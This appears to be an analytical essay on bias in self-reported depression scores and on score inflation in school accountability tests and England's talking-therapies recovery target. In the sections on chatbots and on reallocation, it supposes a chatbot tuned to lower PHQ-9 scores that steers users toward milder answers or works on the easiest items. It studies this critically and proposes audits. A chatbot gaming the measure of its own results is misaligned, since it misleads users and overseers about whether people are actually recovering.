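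Not every study finds the effect. Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022) drew the conclusion in their title, *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*, from seven studies that repeatedly asked people about their feelings in daily life. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* reports no elevation. Anvari and colleagues reply that the seven-study analysis compared people with themselves over time, so real changes in mood could have hidden the effect. They also discuss a randomised diary study of more than 1,200 women that found no elevation, but some of those women first saw the relevant questions several days into the diary. The randomised evidence for a small elevation in negative feelings is good, but it does not support subtracting a fixed number of points from every study.

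### Depression scales given repeatedly

Scores might also keep falling as people repeat a scale. An early experiment, *Effects of retesting with the Beck and Zung depression scales in alcoholics*, randomly assigned 60 inpatients to complete two depression scales once, twice or three times in successive weeks. Comparing the groups' first tests showed no sign of a real change in depression, but scores fell when the same patients answered again.

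In a later study of 237 students, Longwell and Truax had some complete the Beck Depression Inventory every week and others less often. By week five, the weekly group had lower scores. But everyone also completed a different depression scale, the Zung, just once, and the groups did not differ on it. Weekly testing had apparently changed how students answered the Beck inventory without making them less depressed.

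*Impact of measurement frequency on self-reported depressive symptoms* (Geschwind, van Teffelen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design with 70 patients with major depression who were waiting for treatment. The patients completed one of two depression scales either weekly or monthly for nine weeks. Frequency made no detectable difference to their scores on those scales or on a Zung scale at the end. The thesis *Assessment of the random version of the Beck Depression Inventory II* also found that earlier exposure to a depression questionnaire did not lower later scores.

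The patient study is reassuring only about large effects. Geschwind and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations and could analyse only 60 people, so they would almost certainly have missed a difference the size of the PHQ-8 elevation. They also compared patients who answered weekly with patients who answered monthly, and neither group was new to answering after the first questionnaire. On one of the two scales, the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology, the untreated patients' scores fell by 1.13 standard deviations whether they answered weekly or monthly. No clinician rated them at the end, so we don't know whether they had recovered somewhat or only answered differently.

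### The wish to please

People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people do this with computers. In their first study, 30 participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance, answering on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Ratings were highest when participants answered on the computer they were rating. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the sample was small and a 2020 test with robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch did not support it.

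Rating a computer's performance also differs from reporting one's own depression. The Beck thesis found that depression scores correlated very highly with the Edwards Social Desirability Scale. Edwards took his items from a psychiatric inventory, so depressed people may score low on his scale simply because they are depressed. The correlation therefore may not show that people hide symptoms to look good.

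French and colleagues describe how patients may exaggerate their need in order to get a service, and later exaggerate its benefits because they want it to become more widely available. A patient who did both would overstate their depression at the start and understate it at the end, which would inflate the apparent improvement. How often this happens with chatbots is unknown.

### What a control group removes

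Most of the bias from first reports and repetition disappears when researchers randomise people to two groups and question both in the same way. Write the average fall in each group's score as

observed fall = R + M

where R is the real fall in depression and M is the fall in the answers caused by measurement alone. The estimated benefit of the chatbot is then

(R₁ + M₁) − (R₀ + M₀)

with 1 for the chatbot group and 0 for the control group. If M is the same in both, it cancels. Suppose depression really falls by 3 points with the chatbot and by 1 point without it, and measurement lowers everyone's answers by a further 0.7 points. The observed falls are 3.7 and 1.7, and their difference is the correct answer, 2 points. The German trials in which baseline answers stood apart from all later ones could still compare their two groups at follow-up for the same reason.

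Now suppose the chatbot also asks its users the nine questions every week and talks through their answers, while the control group sees the questionnaire only at the beginning and end. If this lowers the chatbot users' scores by another point without changing their depression, their scores fall by 4.7 points and the control group's by 1.7. The estimated effect rises from 2 points to 3, which is 50% too high. These numbers are invented, but French and colleagues identify the same problem in trials that measure one group more than the other. The additional questions can remind people of the treatment or boost its effect.

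Giving the control group the same weekly questions does not always solve this. If monitoring one's mood is part of how the chatbot works, the control group receives part of the treatment, and the trial underestimates the benefit of the whole product. French and colleagues make this point about pedometers, which cannot serve as a neutral measure in a trial of a programme that relies on them. They generally advise using identical procedures, keeping measurement to a minimum and avoiding overlap between measurement and treatment. That overlap is very hard to avoid with a chatbot that asks questions, gives reminders and discusses the answers.

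Questioning both groups equally also cannot remove bias from a wish to please that only one group has. Chatbot users may answer favorably out of gratitude to the chatbot, a motive that people on a waiting list don't have. A bias that cancels out when group averages are compared may still affect the analysis. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that first answers differed from later ones in their variability as well as their average. Since an effect size is calculated by dividing by a standard deviation, using the one from the first assessment can change the effect size even when the difference in points is the same.

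### When software asks the questions

Software can give a questionnaire without changing much about it. Haddox, Mackin and Griffin (2026), in *Psychometric properties and validity of a Mobile Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (MPHQ-9)*, studied a phone version using data from 280 adults with major depression. An app prompted them three times a day for 90 days. Averaged over two weeks, their answers agreed well with the ordinary PHQ-9 and were more stable. Single answers were less dependable. By one method, slightly less than half of the variation in a person's answers was reliable, so an app that reacted to every change would often be reacting to noise. Because everyone had the same schedule of prompts, we cannot tell from this study whether such frequent questioning changed the participants or their answers.

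A chatbot changes the procedure more. HopeBot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, chats with users for up to 20 turns to build rapport before it starts the PHQ-9. It explains items on request and converts free answers into scores from 0 to 3. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) compared it with an ordinary online PHQ-9 in 132 adults in Britain and China. Agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The average difference was 0.05 points. The two versions gave identical totals for 45% of participants but put 28% in different severity categories.

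Everyone completed the ordinary form first, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Participants could remember and repeat their answers, which would exaggerate the agreement. Initial elevation should have made the second score lower, and the conversation may have raised or lowered it. An average difference near zero could therefore be the result of two effects cancelling out. Some participants said the explanations had clarified their feelings, while others said the prompts had made them overthink. Randomising the order would have helped separate these effects.

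The most impressive result for a chatbot comes from *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a ChatGPT interview and the PHQ-9 with psychiatrists' diagnoses in 115 people, 28 of whom had depression. The interview had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.953, compared with 0.859 for the PHQ-9. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with depression scores higher than one without it, counting ties as half.

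ChatGPT asked ten questions based on the seven-item Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen, not the PHQ-9. The 115 participants never completed the Fast Screen on paper, so ChatGPT's advantage over the paper PHQ-9 could come from the conversation or from the different questions. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.45, described as moderate in the abstract and high in the discussion.

The sample was also unusual because Jin and colleagues excluded people with severe depression for safety reasons. Participants with depression had a median PHQ-9 score of just 6. At a cut-off of 9, the PHQ-9 detected only a quarter of them, a far smaller share than in the original validation study. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each instrument, 3 for the interview and 5 for the PHQ-9, using the same people they tested its accuracy on. This usually makes both instruments look more accurate than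 they are, and with 28 cases, a few different answers would noticeably change the figures.

The software in these two chatbot studies had no treatment of its own to evaluate, but Tess, which gave the PHQ-9 to 3,895 Facebook users, did. Dosovitsky and colleagues recruited people with advertisements about depression, loneliness and social isolation, and these users scored 17.6 on average, in the moderately severe range. Tess then talked with them for about six months, asked how useful it had been and offered them the PHQ-9 again. The published analysis covers only the first questionnaire and includes no paper version for comparison. Even perfect agreement with paper on the first questionnaire would be weak evidence about the second, because by then users had come to know Tess and might want to reward it or keep using it.

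A chatbot that interprets free answers can also influence its own results. When a user says "maybe sometimes", for example, HopeBot asks a follow-up question and offers the standard options. A developer who tuned such a system to lower PHQ-9 scores could unintentionally favour follow-up questions that lead users towards milder answers. None of these studies looked for this effect. Doing so would require randomly assigning long-term users to answer either the chatbot or a plain form that the chatbot's developer does not control, and comparing their scores.

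## School tests used for accountability

Nobody in the studies described so far earned a reward for changing the scores, but in the 1990s several American states began to reward and punish schools according to their pupils' results on statewide tests. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers in Kentucky could share millions of dollars in bonuses if scores rose enough, and that schools that fell short could face sanctions such as outside intervention.

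Schools became the best-documented case of people optimising against a validated test because researchers could check the results against a second test. The federally sponsored National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) covers reading and mathematics. Teachers rarely prepare pupils for it because only a sample take it, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and schools gain or lose little by the results. Researchers can therefore use NAEP to audit state tests. If a state's pupils really have become better readers, their NAEP scores should rise along with their scores on the state's own test.

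### What a test covers and what it leaves out

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed a way to separate meaningful score gains from inflated ones, and *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) built on it. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning every aspect of a pupil's performance that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Examples are solving a linear equation and being comfortable with multiple-choice questions.

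Each element has an effective test weight, which is how sensitive the score is to a change in that element alone. If the score S is any function of the elements π₁, π₂ and so on, the weight of element i is the partial derivative

wᵢ = ∂S/∂πᵢ

Suppose 10 of the 50 questions on a mathematics test involve coordinate geometry, at one mark each. If a pupil's chance of getting each of these questions right rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected score rises by one mark, so the weight of coordinate geometry is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. Koretz and Béguin mention a real test that gave coordinate geometry far more weight than the state's standards justified, because algebra questions often involved it incidentally.

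An element's inference weight is its importance to the conclusion people want to draw, such as "this pupil is good at mathematics". Officials seldom spell out these weights, and Koretz and Béguin doubt that anyone can readily put numbers on them. Even a rough comparison of inference weights with test weights shows where a score is vulnerable. A short test has to omit most of a large subject, so much of what matters to the conclusion has no test weight. Skill at eliminating wrong options also affects the score, even though it is irrelevant to the conclusion.

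Teachers under pressure can exploit either mismatch. In reallocation, they move teaching time from topics that the test omits or barely covers to topics that carry many marks. Their pupils improve at those topics, and the marks for each topic are accurate. But the total is misleading because people take it to represent the whole subject, including the parts the class has neglected.

In coaching, teachers concentrate on details of the test that do not matter to the conclusion drawn from its scores. Koretz and Béguin quote a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam whose questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally had whole-number answers. The book advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who memorises these can get full marks on those questions without being able to find the third side of any other right-angled triangle, so even the marks for that one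 topic overstate what the pupil knows.

### Why high correlations offer no protection

Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics are usually good at the others. This correlation ordinarily lets a short test represent a large subject quite well. But it describes differences between pupils, so it does not determine how their geometry changes when a teacher spends more time on algebra.

A hypothetical subject is half algebra and half geometry, but its test covers only algebra. Pupils' abilities in the two halves each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Teachers then replace some geometry lessons with algebra, and every pupil gains 0.5 standard deviations in algebra and nothing in geometry. The correlation stays at 0.9 because adding the same amount to every pupil's algebra ability does not change the differences between pupils, so repeating the validation study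 would not reveal a problem. But the test score has risen by 0.5 while average ability across the two halves has risen by 0.25, so half of the gain is inflation.

More generally, suppose the score is a weighted sum of the elements and somebody has managed to write the inference weights as numbers vᵢ. If each set of weights adds up to 1, then

inflation = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) Δπᵢ

where Δπᵢ is the change in element i. When every element improves by the same amount, the sum is zero, however badly the test samples the subject. Inflation appears when improvement is concentrated in elements whose test weight exceeds their inference weight, and those are the elements that a reward for higher scores encourages teachers to work on.

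### Kentucky

Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) rose quickly. According to Education Week (1994), the average index across five subjects rose from 26.4 to 33.2 in grade 4 in a single year, and the overall index in grade 12 rose from 27.9 to 38.4. But between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS while falling slightly on NAEP.

In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Koretz and Barron (1998) compared Kentucky's test, KIRIS, with other tests and concluded that its gains were "substantially inflated". Unlike a simple multiple-choice test, KIRIS set pupils some practical tasks, and it followed the state's own standards. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that it was one of the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature,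 and that scores can become inflated even on a test that is "right on target" if teachers neglect other important material.

*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a RAND survey in which Kentucky teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge or skills.

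Kentucky reused some test questions, so Koretz and Barron could also check whether schools with large gains did especially well on those questions. They did in three of four mathematics comparisons, though the relationship was modest. There was no relationship in reading. Koretz and Béguin think this method probably understated the problem, because the new questions resembled the reused ones and practice on the reused ones would have helped with both.

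An audit test such as NAEP can also show inflated gains. Lauress Wise, who re-examined Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading results, noted that the average rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, a statistically significant gain. Meanwhile, the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the test because of disabilities or limited English grew from 3.9% to 8.9%. Excluding more pupils who would probably have scored low can raise the average even if no pupil learns more.

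### Texas

Pupils in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so much that people spoke of the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), another RAND study, compared these gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. If NAEP captured all the real improvement, more than half of the TAAS gain was inflation.

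The two tests also gave different results about which pupils had benefited. In 1998 the reading gap between white and black pupils on NAEP was one standard deviation, slightly wider than four years earlier. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and had shrunk a great deal. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because TAAS was easy enough for some pupils to score near the maximum, which left them little room to pull ahead.

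Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. Grissmer and Flanagan's *Exploring Rapid Achievement Gains in North Carolina and Texas* found that these two states made larger combined NAEP gains in those years than any others. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted Klein and colleagues' paper with another RAND team's more favourable account of Texas. Even when pupils in one state learn more than pupils elsewhere, the state's own test can exaggerate how much they have learned.

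Klein and colleagues studied about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools who took tests from the Stanford 9, a commercial series, a few weeks after TAAS. Correlations between tests are normally higher for school averages than for individual students, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
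| Stanford mathematics and Stanford science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| TAAS mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Pupils who did well on one mathematics test tended to do well on the other, but schools with higher TAAS averages did not tend to have higher Stanford averages. Schools with more poor pupils did much worse in Stanford mathematics (a correlation of −0.72) but not in TAAS mathematics (0.13). One possible explanation is that schools with weaker pupils did more to prepare them for TAAS, which removed their usual disadvantage on that test only. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state. With so few schools, the true correlation between school averages on the two tests could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, though even the top of that range is far below 0.78.

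### Two tests across the whole country

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of state tests with NAEP, covering two-year changes in reading and mathematics scores for grades 4 and 8 between 2009 and 2024. It excludes the pandemic interval from 2019 to 2022 and states that had changed their tests, leaving 628 pairs of changes. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations over two years, and NAEP scores rose by 0.014. The difference of roughly 0.05 is a little over half the 0.08 that two earlier studies found in selected states. If it continued for ten years, it would add up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, although states replace their tests too often for anyone to observe this.

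They did not identify what caused the excess. It may be score inflation, or state tests may cover more of what local schools teach than NAEP does. The excess also varied by period, from zero in 2011–13 to 0.085 in 2013–15, though the 2013–15 figure is based on only 26 pairs.

The estimated correlation between states' gains on their own tests and their gains on NAEP was 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, after correction for sampling error. States that improved most on their own tests were therefore often not the ones that improved most on NAEP. The correlation would have been perfect if every state's gain on its own test had exceeded its NAEP gain by the same amount. The correlation since 2015 could be as high as 0.87 if states make large errors when they link one year's test to the next, but their technical reports do not contain enough information to check this.

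Changes in a state's NAEP scores are also noisy. About 1,750 pupils in a state typically take each test, and the reliability of the two-year changes was only 0.49, meaning that about half of the variation between states in these changes was real and the rest was error. Since 2015 the reliability has been 0.38. The typical error in one state's NAEP change was 0.044 standard deviations, about the same size as the average excess. Averaging hundreds of comparisons can therefore reveal an excess of 0.05, but NAEP cannot show whether a particular state's scores rose by 0.05 too much.

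State test scores were useful despite their bias. Reardon and colleagues subtracted the average excess and pulled each state's change strongly towards the national average. The corrected scores estimated true NAEP progress with a typical error of 0.032, compared with 0.044 for NAEP itself. Using both tests reduced the error to 0.026. A precise but biased score can still help once an audit has measured the bias, though the correction may fail if the bias later changes.

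### Audit questions inside the test

A separate audit test is often unavailable, and pupils may not try as hard on a test that does not count. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which place audit questions inside the main test. Some audit questions cover important content that the test usually omits, to detect reallocation. Others present familiar content in an unfamiliar style, to detect coaching. On the Massachusetts exam, such a question might require pupils to find the third side of a triangle whose sides are not in one of the memorised ratios.

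Suppose pupils answer 60% of ordinary questions and 50% of audit questions correctly in the first year, and 70% and 52% in the second. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 18, which suggests score inflation. Differences in effort or in who took the test are less likely to explain the change than they would be in a comparison with NAEP, because the same pupils answered both kinds of question at the same sitting.

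It is hard to decide when to add audit questions. Designers who include them from the start can measure the gap before anyone has had time to prepare for the test. But they do not yet know which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers may learn to recognise the audit questions. One solution is to calibrate several sets at the start and rotate them. Designers who wait a few years can target shortcuts they have seen in classrooms and preparation books, but they will not know how large the gap would have been without inflation. They can still check whether the gap is larger in schools where scores have risen fastest.

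*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reported the first three trials, in mathematics tests for three grades where earlier research had documented inflation. The audit questions worked as intended in many cases. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was associated with school poverty and with having scored just below the "proficient" level the year before. Schools have a particular incentive to prepare those pupils, because a few more marks will change their category. Several other comparisons found nothing. The trials had what the researchers called "severe conservative biases", which would tend to hide inflation, so the null results do not show that it was absent. They also do not show that the questions could detect it reliably.

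Audit questions also face a political obstacle, because everyone in an accountability system wants scores to rise, and these questions can only reduce the reported gains or leave them unchanged. Koretz and Béguin concluded that self-monitoring would need either a policy change or an independent organisation with no stake in the gains.

### Whether cheating explains the gains

Phelps (2010) argues in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax security, not high stakes, causes score inflation, because it lets educators cheat whatever the stakes. His main evidence dates from 1987, when John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on elementary achievement tests. Schools bought many of these tests from commercial publishers and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time,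 reuse the same test for years and mark the answers themselves.

Phelps points out that all but one of Cannell's tests had low stakes by the modern definition, since no law attached consequences to the scores. In his reanalysis, scores were no more inflated in states that also ran high-stakes programmes. Low stakes alone therefore do not make a test a reliable check on other tests' scores. A commentary in the Nonpartisan Education Review on Koretz's work adds that experiments on coaching have found only modest effects, too small to explain the largest score gains.

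*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) found cheating in New York, where teachers lifted pupils' scores over the pass marks on the state's Regents exams until a series of reforms stopped them. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, so nobody can rule out cheating there either. The Kentucky result on reused questions also fits Phelps's account, because a school that had leaked the old questions would do unusually well on them too.

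His argument is weaker against NAEP. Trained outsiders with no stake in the results administer it, although in the state samples some may work for the local school district. The faults Cannell found in commercial tests do not justify distrusting NAEP when it shows smaller gains than a state's own test. Cheating also cannot explain why Kentucky's teachers gave so much credit to preparation and familiarity. The administrators in Cannell's data also had something to gain, because they used the scores to advertise their own performance. A company that publishes its chatbot's PHQ-9 results has a similar motive, even if no regulator rewards it.

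Both explanations are probably correct, but none of these comparisons shows how much each contributes. They need different remedies, because better security can prevent leaked questions and altered answers but will not stop a teacher from dropping geometry.

### Reallocation on the PHQ-9

The same framework applies to a depression score. Suppose a woman scores 14 on the PHQ-9 and starts using a chatbot that its developer has tuned to lower PHQ-9 scores. The tuning favoured advice about bedtimes, exercise and regular meals because it lowered scores fastest. Eight weeks later, she scores 9.

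| PHQ-9 item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep | 3 | 1 |
| Energy | 2 | 1 |
| Appetite | 1 | 0 |
| Worthlessness | 2 | 2 |
| Concentration | 1 | 0 |
| Moving slowly or being restless | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

Her score has fallen by the usual five points, from 14 to 9, which moves her from moderate to mild depression and below the screening cut-off of 10. She is sleeping and eating better, and she has answered every question accurately. But she is as sad and as uninterested in life as before, and she still feels worthless and has thoughts of death or self-harm. Those four items made up seven of the 14 points in her first score and make up seven of the nine in her second.

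This pattern is reallocation. Every item has the same test weight, because a one-point drop on any of them lowers the total by one, but the items differ in inference weight for somebody who wants to know whether she is recovering from depression. The difference matters less in ordinary treatment, because symptoms tend to improve together and a fall in the total usually means mood has improved too. Tuning for the total removes the reason to expect this. The pattern could still be an early stage of a genuine recovery in which sleep improves before mood, and only later assessments would show whether it was.

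If the chatbot had instead coached her, changing only how she read "bothered", as in the earlier oversleeping example, both her answer on sleep and her total would be misleading. A developer who looked only at the item scores could spot the reallocation in the table but might mistake coaching for better sleep.

### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

In one respect, a depression score is easier to improve artificially than a school test score. A patient can mark 0 ("not at all") on any PHQ-9 item at any time, and nobody else can directly check how sad she feels. A pupil who does not know the right answer to a mathematics question can only guess, copy or use a trick.

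The PHQ-9 also leaves out less than a school test does, since it covers every diagnostic criterion for depression, while a few dozen questions cannot cover a mathematics curriculum. It omits loneliness and anxiety, but this is a serious problem only if somebody uses the score to measure well-being. However, every version of a chatbot will be tested on the same nine items, whereas school systems can write new questions each year, including a few that nobody expects.

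Many teachers care whether pupils can do geometry, and some will keep teaching it even if this lowers their test results. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, optimizes only the reward, and it can test far more variations than a school can. But a developer can randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and return to an earlier version if an audit goes badly, whereas a school cannot undo a year of lessons.

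The excess of 0.05 standard deviations every two years arose from thousands of schools working under particular rules, so it can't be used to forecast inflation in PHQ-9 scores. A model trained directly on a score could inflate it by much more or much less.

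## The PHQ-9 as a recovery target in England's talking therapies service

England's public talking-therapy service has a recovery target based partly on PHQ-9 scores. The government launched the service in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), and the National Health Service (NHS) renamed it NHS Talking Therapies in 2023. Its therapists treat depression and anxiety disorders, mostly with CBT. People with milder symptoms usually start with guided self-help or a computerised course, while those with more severe symptoms typically see a therapist every week.

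Patients in the service complete the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 anxiety scale before every session, starting with the initial assessment, according to *Talking Therapy* (Oparina, Krekel and Srisuma, 2024). Therapists use the answers to plan the session, and supervisors and managers review them. The same answers also determine whether the service meets its recovery target.

### What counts as recovery

A patient counts as a "case" if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. Recovery means starting treatment as a case on either scale and finishing below the cut-off on both. Reliable improvement means a fall of at least six points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7, provided the other score has not risen by its own threshold or more. Reliable recovery requires both. For some anxiety disorders, therapists add a more specific questionnaire.

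A fall from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 can count as recovery but not as reliable recovery. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) put the recovery rate at 50.7% and the reliable recovery rate at 48.1%. The difference was 1,279 patients who counted as recovered without a reliable change in their scores.

Even reliable recovery does not require any improvement in depression. If a woman's GAD-7 score falls from 12 to 7 while her PHQ-9 score rises from 4 to 9, she counts as reliably recovered under these rules, because a five-point rise on the PHQ-9 is too small to count as deterioration.

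The service originally aimed for at least half of patients who completed treatment to recover, and it first met this target in January 2017, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *The IAPT Manual*. The current 50% target is for reliable recovery. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* raises it to 51% by the end of 2026/27 and 53% by the end of 2028/29. Over the same two years, services must increase courses of treatment from 805,000 to 915,000.

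### Who counts as having completed treatment

NHS England's *Service standards* set a low threshold for a course of treatment, defining it as at least two sessions followed by discharge. *Adherence to NHS Talking Therapies* (2026), an evaluation of the service by the Strategy Unit, defines adherence as at least five sessions.

The official recovery rate excludes people who leave earlier, and the percentage depends heavily on which patients are in the denominator. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026) reports that 26,698 patients reliably recovered that month.

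| Referrals in the denominator, June 2026 | Number | Share who reliably recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Finished a course and started as a case | 55,518 | 48.1% |
| Finished a course | 58,029 | 46.0% |
| Ended for any reason | 160,175 | 16.7% |

Steve Griffiths and a colleague at the University of Chester made the same comparison for 2011–12, as reported in Pulse's *Psychological therapies ‘only helping one in ten people’, concludes new analysis*. The official recovery rate was 44%, but the rate was 22% among everyone who had entered treatment and 12% among everyone referred.

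David Clark, a psychologist who helped to found the service, told Pulse that it was inappropriate to include everyone referred. He said the service had always intended many people to receive one session of assessment and advice, and that this was enough for many of them. His objection is reasonable, because the 12% figure counts everyone who left early as a failure, including people who got better or needed a different service. But the official rate leaves these people out, and they may not resemble those who stay. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports the NHS as saying that most people who do not complete a course have more serious mental health problems.

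Small changes in who completes treatment can decide whether the service meets its target. In May 2026, services needed another 949 reliable recoveries to reach 50%. They would also have reached it with no additional recoveries if 1,898 of the patients who did not recover had left after one session.

### Where patients start

The cut-off also makes equal improvements count differently. Suppose every patient at one clinic starts at 14 on the PHQ-9 and falls to 8, while every patient at another starts at 22 and falls to 11. If everyone's anxiety score ends below 8, the first clinic's reliable recovery rate is 100% and the second's is zero, although the second clinic's patients improved by nearly twice as many points. A manager who cared only about the target would give extra sessions to patients just above the cut-off, much as American schools had a reason to concentrate on pupils just below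 "proficient".

Some patients would cross the cut-off without treatment. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so their next scores are lower on average, an effect known as regression to the mean. If nothing else changes, the expected later score of somebody who first scores x is

μ + r(x − μ)

where μ is the average score in the population the patients come from and r is the correlation between scores on the two occasions.

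In an invented example, scores have an average of 8, a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.7 between first and later scores. People who start at 11 will average 10.1 later, and if scores are roughly normal, about 43% of them will be below 10. Only about 10% will also have fallen by at least six points, so the reliable recovery rule excludes most of these chance recoveries. The rule excludes none of the chance recoveries among people who start at 15, because anyone who falls from 15 to below 10 has dropped at least six points. About 17% of them would meet both requirements without treatment. These rates would be higher if people also score higher the first time because the questions are new.

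### When the last score is taken

A therapist who sees a patient's score every week can choose to end treatment after a good one. *Psychological therapies for depression and cardiovascular risk* describes clinicians as ending a course partly based on whether the patient has met the improvement criteria. This is sensible care, since people who are well do not need more therapy, but it also makes a patient's final score more likely to be low by chance.

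Suppose a man starts at 16 on the PHQ-9 and improves to a steady level of 11, with his anxiety score below the cut-off. The standard error of a single score, calculated earlier from McMillan and colleagues' data, is about 1.66 points, so he has about an 18% chance of scoring below 10 in any given week. If his last session is fixed in advance, that is also his chance of counting as reliably recovered. If his therapist instead discharges him the first time he scores below 10, his chance of counting as reliably recovered within eight sessions is 80%. The real figure would be lower, because the PHQ-9 covers two weeks and errors in successive weekly scores are probably related.

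Oparina and colleagues found that most of the gain in reliable recovery came in the last two sessions, whether patients had three sessions or thirteen. They suggest that therapists may be ending treatment once patients pass a threshold. The same pattern would appear if patients really recovered and therapists then discharged them promptly. A questionnaire some months later would help to distinguish the two explanations, but PoliticsHome reported that NHS trusts are not required to follow patients up and that several do not.

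### Scott's diagnostic interviews

The best-known independent check produced a much lower recovery rate. In *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, Scott (2018) reported on 90 people he had assessed as an expert witness in personal injury cases. He used the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders, which covers the symptoms of each diagnosis in turn. By his count, 9.2% had recovered from all their disorders. Among the 48 with depression, 14.9% had recovered from it.

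In one of his cases, a woman with a phobia of car travel was discharged after her phobia score fell to zero, even though she still met the criteria for a phobia. She had stopped avoiding cars but was still highly anxious in them.

The gap between Scott's 9.2% and the official rate of almost half does not measure how much the PHQ-9 overstates recovery. Scott's 90 people included 26 who had attended fewer than two treatment sessions and would not have been counted in the official rate. He also required recovery from every disorder a person had, including post-traumatic stress disorder, which 36 people had. The 9.2% is itself unclear, because he reports that seven people recovered, which is 7.8% of 90.

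The service had sent family doctors before-and-after scores for only 29 of these people. Of the 25 who had usable scores and started as cases, six (24%) had recovered on both questionnaires, so Scott's clients had done badly even by the service's own measure. Scott did not report how many of those six were still ill at interview, which is the figure needed to test for inflation.

The sample was not random either. Everyone had made an injury claim at some point and had used services in north-west England, and one person carried out all the assessments. Scott argued that litigation had not distorted the results, because recovery from at least one disorder was about as common among people treated before their claim (14.3%) as among those treated after it began (12.7%). But these percentages represent three and eight people, too few to rule out a substantial difference. He acknowledged that his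 clients might not be typical and called for an independent study of consecutive patients.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Wakefield and colleagues concluded that the service's results approached the 50% recovery rate found in randomised trials of CBT. In *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme does what...*, Scott (2020) objected that the meta-analysis had used only the 29 people from his study who had questionnaire scores and had ignored the interviews. He wrote that none of the service's own studies had included an independent diagnostic assessment, and that most counted only patients who had completed treatment. He also pointed out that the meta-analysis declared no conflict of interest, although its corresponding author, Stephen Kellett, was an IAPT programme director.

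Scott was right that the 29 people were a poor basis for conclusions, although his own 2018 article had used them to suggest that the service's true recovery rate was about a quarter. His strongest objection was that the meta-analysis did not compare outcomes with what would have happened without the service. He cited a 2006 study of more than 11,000 counselling clients, done before the service existed, which found recovery rates of 50–60%. That study used a different questionnaire and different patients, so it cannot show that the service added nothing.

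In *Medical approaches to suffering are limited*, Binnie (2018) agreed that Scott was right to question the recovery rates but rejected his proposal for more formal diagnosis. Their disagreement is partly about what recovery means, since somebody can be much less distressed and still meet the criteria for a disorder.

### Reports of manipulated data

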